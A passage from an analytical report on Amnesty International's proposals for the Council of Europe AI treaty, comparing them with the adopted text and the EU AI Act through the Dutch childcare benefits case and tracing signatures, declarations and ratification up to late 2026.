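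Amnesty worked from documents, chiefly the Dutch Data Protection Authority's 2020 investigation, government papers and a parliamentary inquiry, and sent its findings to the Dutch government for comment. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 each. These figures cover the whole scandal, which also involved harsh rules and bad administration, and Amnesty did not attribute all the harm to the model. They don't show how many people the model selected, or how many it selected because of their nationality.

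Suppose a tax office used a similar model today and it flagged a parent without Dutch nationality, in a country where the draft treaty, Amnesty's version of it or the 2024 text of the AI Act was fully in effect. The dispute over private companies would not affect the case, because a tax office is a public authority.

| What the parent needs | March 2024 draft | Amnesty's version | EU AI Act (2024 text) |
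|---|---|---|---|
| To know that the model exists | No public register | A public register and a published impact assessment | A public register under Article 49, and notice from the tax office |
| To know why it flagged her | Information "where appropriate and applicable" | An explanation, without that condition | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, under Article 86 |
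| To complain | A complaint to a competent authority | A complaint to an authority or a court | A complaint to a market surveillance authority under Article 85 |
| To reverse the decision or obtain compensation | Effective remedies, as far as existing obligations require them | A right to an effective remedy against the tax office | Remedies under other laws |
| Help from an organisation | If national law allows it | A right to support her and bring its own case | It can complain to the authority. Its access to court depends on other laws. |

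The Act would very probably classify the model as high-risk, because it covers systems that public authorities use to assess, reduce or reclaim essential benefits. The tax office could not avoid this classification by arguing that the model only selected files for human review, because Article 6(3) exempts some systems that perform minor or preparatory tasks, but never those that profile people.

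For the parent, the main difference is between having a right to information and getting it only when the government judges that appropriate. The Dutch authorities often refused parents access to their files, and under the draft they could have argued that revealing the model's risk factors would help fraudsters. They would have had to defend that argument under human rights law, but the parent would first have needed to know that the model existed. Human review would not have helped her much, since the officials who reviewed the files didn't know why the model had selected those files.

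A proper assessment before 2013 might have helped more than any remedy afterwards. According to Amnesty International, the tax authorities did not assess the model's human rights risks before using it. Amnesty's version would have required them to publish an assessment, and they would have struggled to justify the nationality field in it. Article 27 of the EU AI Act also requires an assessment of who could be harmed and how, but the draft treaty could leave this to general risk categories.

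None of the three texts would have been enough if officials lied, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority said the tax authorities had repeatedly misled it. Amnesty's proposed bans would not clearly have covered the model either. In 2021 Amnesty had asked the Dutch government to ban the use of nationality data in risk scoring for law enforcement and the use of self-learning algorithms for public decisions with legal effect. Its 2024 submission included neither ban, although both fitted this case better than any ban it did propose.

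### How Amnesty judged the AI Act and the treaty

Amnesty International never systematically compared the Convention with the EU AI Act, and it did not present the Act as a model. When the European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, Amnesty said in *EU: Artificial Intelligence rulebook fails to stop proliferation of abusive technologies* (2024) that the EU had put industry and law enforcement ahead of human rights. It advised other countries to learn from the EU's "failure to adequately regulate AI technologies".

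On 3 April, Amnesty International then published a longer assessment, *EU's AI Act fails to set gold standard for human rights* (2024), a joint analysis by eleven contributors, including its adviser Mher Hakobyan. The analysis credited campaigners with winning impact assessments and registration duties for some deployers. Amnesty requested both for the treaty eight days later. The analysis's main criticisms can be checked against the Act.

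**National security.** Amnesty opposed the exemptions in both texts. Article 2(3) of the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a government or a company. The word "exclusively" makes this exemption narrower on its face than the treaty's, which covers activities "related to" national security. The joint analysis called the EU's exemption a worrying precedent and noted that the treaty now had a broad one too. The EU's exemption could plausibly have influenced the treaty's, since the Commission negotiated the treaty for the EU, but the analysis gave no evidence that it did.

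The EU AI Act would have been a weak precedent for Amnesty's demand on research. Article 2(6) exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and another paragraph exempts most testing before release. But the second exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Act, like the treaty, can apply to tests on real people.

**Bans.** The 27 EU governments agreed on a list of prohibited practices in the Act, which weakens the argument that a treaty could not have one. But the Act's list, in Article 5, is much narrower than Amnesty's. It bans emotion recognition only at work and in education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public for purposes such as finding missing people or suspects in serious crimes. The ban on crime prediction covers forecasts about individuals based solely on profiling or personality traits,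 but not forecasts about places.

Amnesty International cited its December 2023 statement to argue that the EU AI Act does not apply to EU companies when they develop systems for export. This is broadly correct, because Article 5 bans putting certain systems on the EU market or using them there, but not making them for sale abroad. The draft treaty had no export ban either.

**Registers and assessments.** The joint analysis objected that private deployers do not have to register high-risk systems, and that police and migration authorities register theirs in a section closed to the public. Article 49 confirms both points. The analysis also objected that, in impact assessments, deployers only have to say what they will do once harm occurs and have no explicit duty to prevent it. It could have added that Article 27 exempts most private companies from these assessments. The article mainly covers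 public bodies, private providers of public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance.

According to the analysis, public interest organisations could not complain to national authorities. That is hard to reconcile with Article 85 of the Act, which lets "any natural or legal person", including an organisation such as Amnesty, complain if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The doubts in the analysis about how effective the authorities would be are better founded, since the authorities must take complaints into account but do not have to give the complainant a remedy.

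A civil society statement of September 2023 attacked what became Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act, which lets a developer decide that its system is not high-risk even though it belongs to a category listed as high-risk. The developer must document its reasons and register the system, and authorities can overrule the decision. Amnesty cited the statement in its submission, then wrote that the draft treaty posed "an even bigger risk of private sector exclusion".

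That judgment was right. The Act lets a developer take a single system out of the high-risk rules, subject to checks, whereas the treaty lets a government choose not to apply Chapters II to VI to any company in the country, except when the company acts for a public authority. This difference matters more in countries that join the treaty without a comparable law than in the EU, where the Act binds companies anyway.

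## What became of Amnesty's proposals, April 2024 to December 2026

The Parliamentary Assembly had almost no time to consider Amnesty International's proposals. Amnesty made its submission on 11 April 2024. The Assembly referred the draft treaty to its Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights on 15 April and voted on 18 April. The vote was unanimous, according to Agence Europe.

Ævarsdóttir, the committee's rapporteur, covered Amnesty's submission in one paragraph, listing its nine groups of demands without comment. She then proposed eleven amendments to the treaty, which the Assembly adopted in its Opinion 303 after changing only a few words. On 17 May the Committee of Ministers adopted the treaty without any of the eleven amendments.

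### From Amnesty's demands to the adopted text

The Assembly agreed with Amnesty about national security and defence, but proposed nothing on several of its more detailed demands.

| Subject | Amnesty's demand | Assembly's proposal | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | The treaty's duties apply to all companies | No amendment, but a call on member states to choose those duties | Article 3(1)(b): each Party chooses those duties or "other appropriate measures" |
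| National security | Exceptions case by case, under the three-part test | Restrictions only where "necessary" and consistent with human rights law | Article 3(2): a Party need not apply the treaty |
| Defence | No exclusion, and bans on some autonomous weapons | The same rule as for national security, with nothing specific on weapons | Article 3(4): outside the treaty |
| Research | Covered from conception to testing | Nothing | Article 3(3): outside the treaty before release, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |
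| Regional governments | The treaty applies at every level | Nothing | Article 33: a federal state may limit its obligations through a reservation |
| Bans | A list of prohibited practices | Mechanisms for a moratorium, ban or limits, with no list | Article 16(4): each Party must "assess the need" |
| Courts | Access to courts as well as other bodies | A reference to judicial authorities or judicial review, in the treaty or its explanatory report | Article 14(2)(c): complaints to "competent authorities" |
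| Human review | No specific demand | A reference to human review | Article 15(1): "effective procedural guarantees", with no mention of human review |
| Registers | Public databases of AI systems and their users | Nothing | Article 14(2)(a): documentation, but no public register |
| Due diligence | Due diligence by developers, published impact assessments by deployers | Nothing | Article 16: general measures to manage risk |
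| Public interest groups | A right to support victims and bring cases | Nothing | No such right |

The Assembly came closest to Amnesty's position on national security. Its amendment would have let a government restrict the treaty only where necessary to protect national security or defence. It did not spell out the whole three-part test, but Ævarsdóttir suggested that the explanatory report could do so. She also pointed out, as Amnesty had not, that Parties must report on how they deal with private companies but not on their use of the national security exemption. A government can therefore exempt an AI surveillance system without telling the other Parties.

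The Assembly's amendment on bans would have done more than its wording suggests. Ævarsdóttir intended it to make governments prohibit, suspend or limit any practice that either national authorities or the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, considered incompatible with human rights. This would have made it harder for one country to keep using a system that the others had rejected. Amnesty wanted bans from the start, which the amendment would not have imposed. Article 16(4) of the adopted treaty differs from the March draft only in grammar.

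Ævarsdóttir also agreed with critics that phrases such as "seek to ensure" could make the treaty hard to enforce, but she proposed no amendment to remove them. They remain in the articles on democratic processes, on telling people they are dealing with an AI system, on harmful impacts and on public consultation.

The ministers' reasons for leaving out the amendments are not clear, but they most likely wanted to avoid reopening an agreed text. The Committee of Ministers represents the same 46 governments whose negotiators had settled the text in March with the EU and eleven non-member states, and even a modest amendment on national security would have meant renegotiating it.

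### Why the Assembly did not try to amend the clause on companies

Ævarsdóttir agreed with Amnesty about private companies, but she thought it "rather unrealistic" to expect all the negotiating parties to reopen such a difficult compromise, so she decided to work within it. The Assembly called on every Council of Europe member state to choose to apply the treaty's duties to companies when ratifying it, and asked the Conference of the Parties to review how each Party used the clause. She expected reporting and peer pressure to persuade the others to do the same over time.

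The decision was not entirely consistent, since the Assembly did ask governments to reopen the clause on national security. Ævarsdóttir explained that she could have accepted a conditional opt-out for companies, but not a complete exemption for national security. In hindsight she gave up very little, because the ministers took up none of the Assembly's amendments and one on companies would almost certainly have failed too. Her appeal to member states was more practical because a government could follow it without anyone else's consent.

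### How much influence Amnesty had

Ævarsdóttir wrote that she had based her amendments on some of the stakeholders' proposals or on drafting suggestions she had already made to the negotiators. She did not attribute any amendment to Amnesty. Where the two agreed, she usually had an earlier source:

- She adapted the national security amendment partly from Option C of the December 2023 draft, and CINGO had sent the Assembly its own amendment on the subject.
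- She described her wording on bans as similar to earlier drafts.
- The Assembly had called for judicial review of AI in policing and criminal justice in 2020.
- Amnesty wanted the treaty to recognise the right to a healthy environment, and the Assembly proposed an article on health and the environment. But CINGO had asked for the same thing, and the drafts of December 2023 and January 2024 had contained such an article.

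The opinion includes none of Amnesty's more distinctive demands, such as public registers, due diligence for developers, or a right for organisations to bring cases. One would expect to find some of these if Amnesty had shaped the opinion. It does include protection for whistleblowers and a role for national parliaments, neither of which Amnesty had requested.

The submission may still have had some effect. Support from a well-known organisation may have made Ævarsdóttir more confident about amendments she already favoured, or helped to persuade other members of the Assembly. But she had followed the negotiations for two years, and Amnesty wrote to her only five days before the date of her report. By then, the submission could do little more than support one side of an argument that both sides knew well.

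### Norway, Ukraine and the EU declare their choice

Under Article 3(1)(b), a state can say how it will deal with private companies when it signs the treaty or when it ratifies it. A signatory that has said nothing therefore still has until ratification to decide, and has not refused to apply the treaty's duties to companies.

By October 2026 three of the 21 signatories had made a declaration. The Dutch government's treaty database reproduces all three. Norway declared when it signed, in September 2024, that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors. Ukraine signed in May 2025 and chose "other appropriate measures", without saying what they would be. The EU signed in September 2024 and declared when it ratified, on 15 May 2026, that it would apply the same chapters to companies through the AI Act.

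Ukraine's declaration shows that Amnesty was right to worry about the clause. Ævarsdóttir had expected every member state that ratified to choose full application. Ukraine, the first member state to choose otherwise, has not explained what companies will have to do. However, it has not ratified, and any Party can change its declaration at any time. Ukraine could still choose full application, and Norway could switch to the weaker option.

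The Assembly's appeal has done rather well so far in terms of the number of countries. The EU's declaration covers its 27 members, so with Norway, 28 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states are on course to apply the treaty's duties to companies. Whether that would satisfy Amnesty depends on how much the AI Act requires of those companies.

### What the EU's choice means in practice

The European Parliament consented to the EU's ratification of the Council of Europe treaty on 11 March 2026, by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions. The Council of the European Union, which represents the EU's governments, then approved the treaty in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026). According to the decision, the EU will implement the treaty "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law, including laws on discrimination, data protection, online platforms, political advertising and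 defective products.

The EU has formally chosen to apply the treaty's duties to private companies, as Amnesty asked, but it is relying mainly on the AI Act, which Amnesty considers inadequate. For example, the Act generally does not require a private employer that uses AI to sort job applications to register the system or publish an impact assessment, both of which Amnesty wanted.

The EU's declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention companies that develop systems in the EU purely for sale abroad, which Amnesty had criticised the Act for leaving out. The declaration therefore gives European exporters no new obligations, but Article 3(1)(b) still requires the EU to address the risks from private companies' AI in general, so another Party could ask what it is doing about exports.

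The EU AI Act's duties apply in stages. The 2024 text set February 2025 for the bans and August 2026 for most of the rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, six months before the EU ratified the treaty, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and welfare. The treaty sets no deadline for companies to comply, so a delay to the Act also delays much of what the EU has promised under the treaty.

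On national security, the EU's decision moves further from what Amnesty wanted. Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required" to apply the treaty to national security activities, which leaves it free to do so. The Council of the European Union describes these activities simply as "excluded", and tells the Commission not to discuss or take any position on them in the Conference of the Parties. The legal reason is that national security is the responsibility of the EU's member states. But under the same decision, only the EU should become a Party, so the 27 member states will not have their own seats from which to raise the subject, which largely closes off the Conference to them as a way to narrow the exemption.

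### Signatures and ratifications

The treaty was not in force in early December 2026. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed. In late October, the Dutch database showed only the EU's ratification. Even if four states had also ratified by the end of that month, the treaty could not have entered into force before February 2027.

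The EU counts towards the five parties needed for the convention to enter into force, but not towards the three that must be Council of Europe member states. Because the EU has decided that only the Union should join, and not its 27 members individually, those three must come from the other 19 of the Council's 46 member states unless the EU changes its approach. Fifteen of the 19 have signed, including Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

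The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the negotiations, confirmed in February 2025 that it intended to ratify the convention. But CADE's *Switzerland signs Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reported that public consultation on the necessary changes to Swiss law would begin only by the end of 2026.

The negotiators gave up uniform coverage of private companies to gain global reach. The five governments that had reportedly threatened not to sign a treaty covering companies, including the United States, have all signed the weaker version, so the concession worked to that extent. But a signature does not bind a state to the treaty's duties, and none of the five had ratified by October 2026. Six of the eleven non-member states that took part in the talks, including Australia and Mexico, had not even signed.

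### What Amnesty could still obtain

It is unclear whether Amnesty International has publicly assessed the adopted treaty, its signature or the EU's ratification. The clauses Amnesty criticised in April 2024 remain in the final text, so most of its objections still apply. Amending the treaty would be very difficult because an amendment takes effect only once every Party has accepted it.

One of Amnesty International's less prominent demands could still be met. Amnesty wanted governments to give civil society and the people affected by AI a real part in carrying out the treaty, with funding for their representatives and limits on industry lobbying. It asked for these obligations to go into the rules of procedure of the Conference of the Parties. Those rules do not exist yet. The Parties must agree on them by consensus within a year of the treaty's entry into force, and could include a right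 for civil society to attend meetings without amending the treaty.

The EU intends to ask for 27 votes in the Conference, one for each of its member states. If the treaty started with the EU and four other Parties holding one vote each, the EU would cast 27 of the 31 votes. The other four could refuse the EU's request, because the Parties must agree on the rules by consensus. In that case, the Commission should propose letting the EU's member states join alongside it, which would give them seats.

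The Conference will also decide what governments must include in their reports on private companies. It could ask a Party that chose "other appropriate measures" to name them, say which companies they cover and explain what happens to a company that ignores them. But a Party's first report isn't due until two years after the treaty takes effect for that Party, so a government could wait until 2029 to answer.
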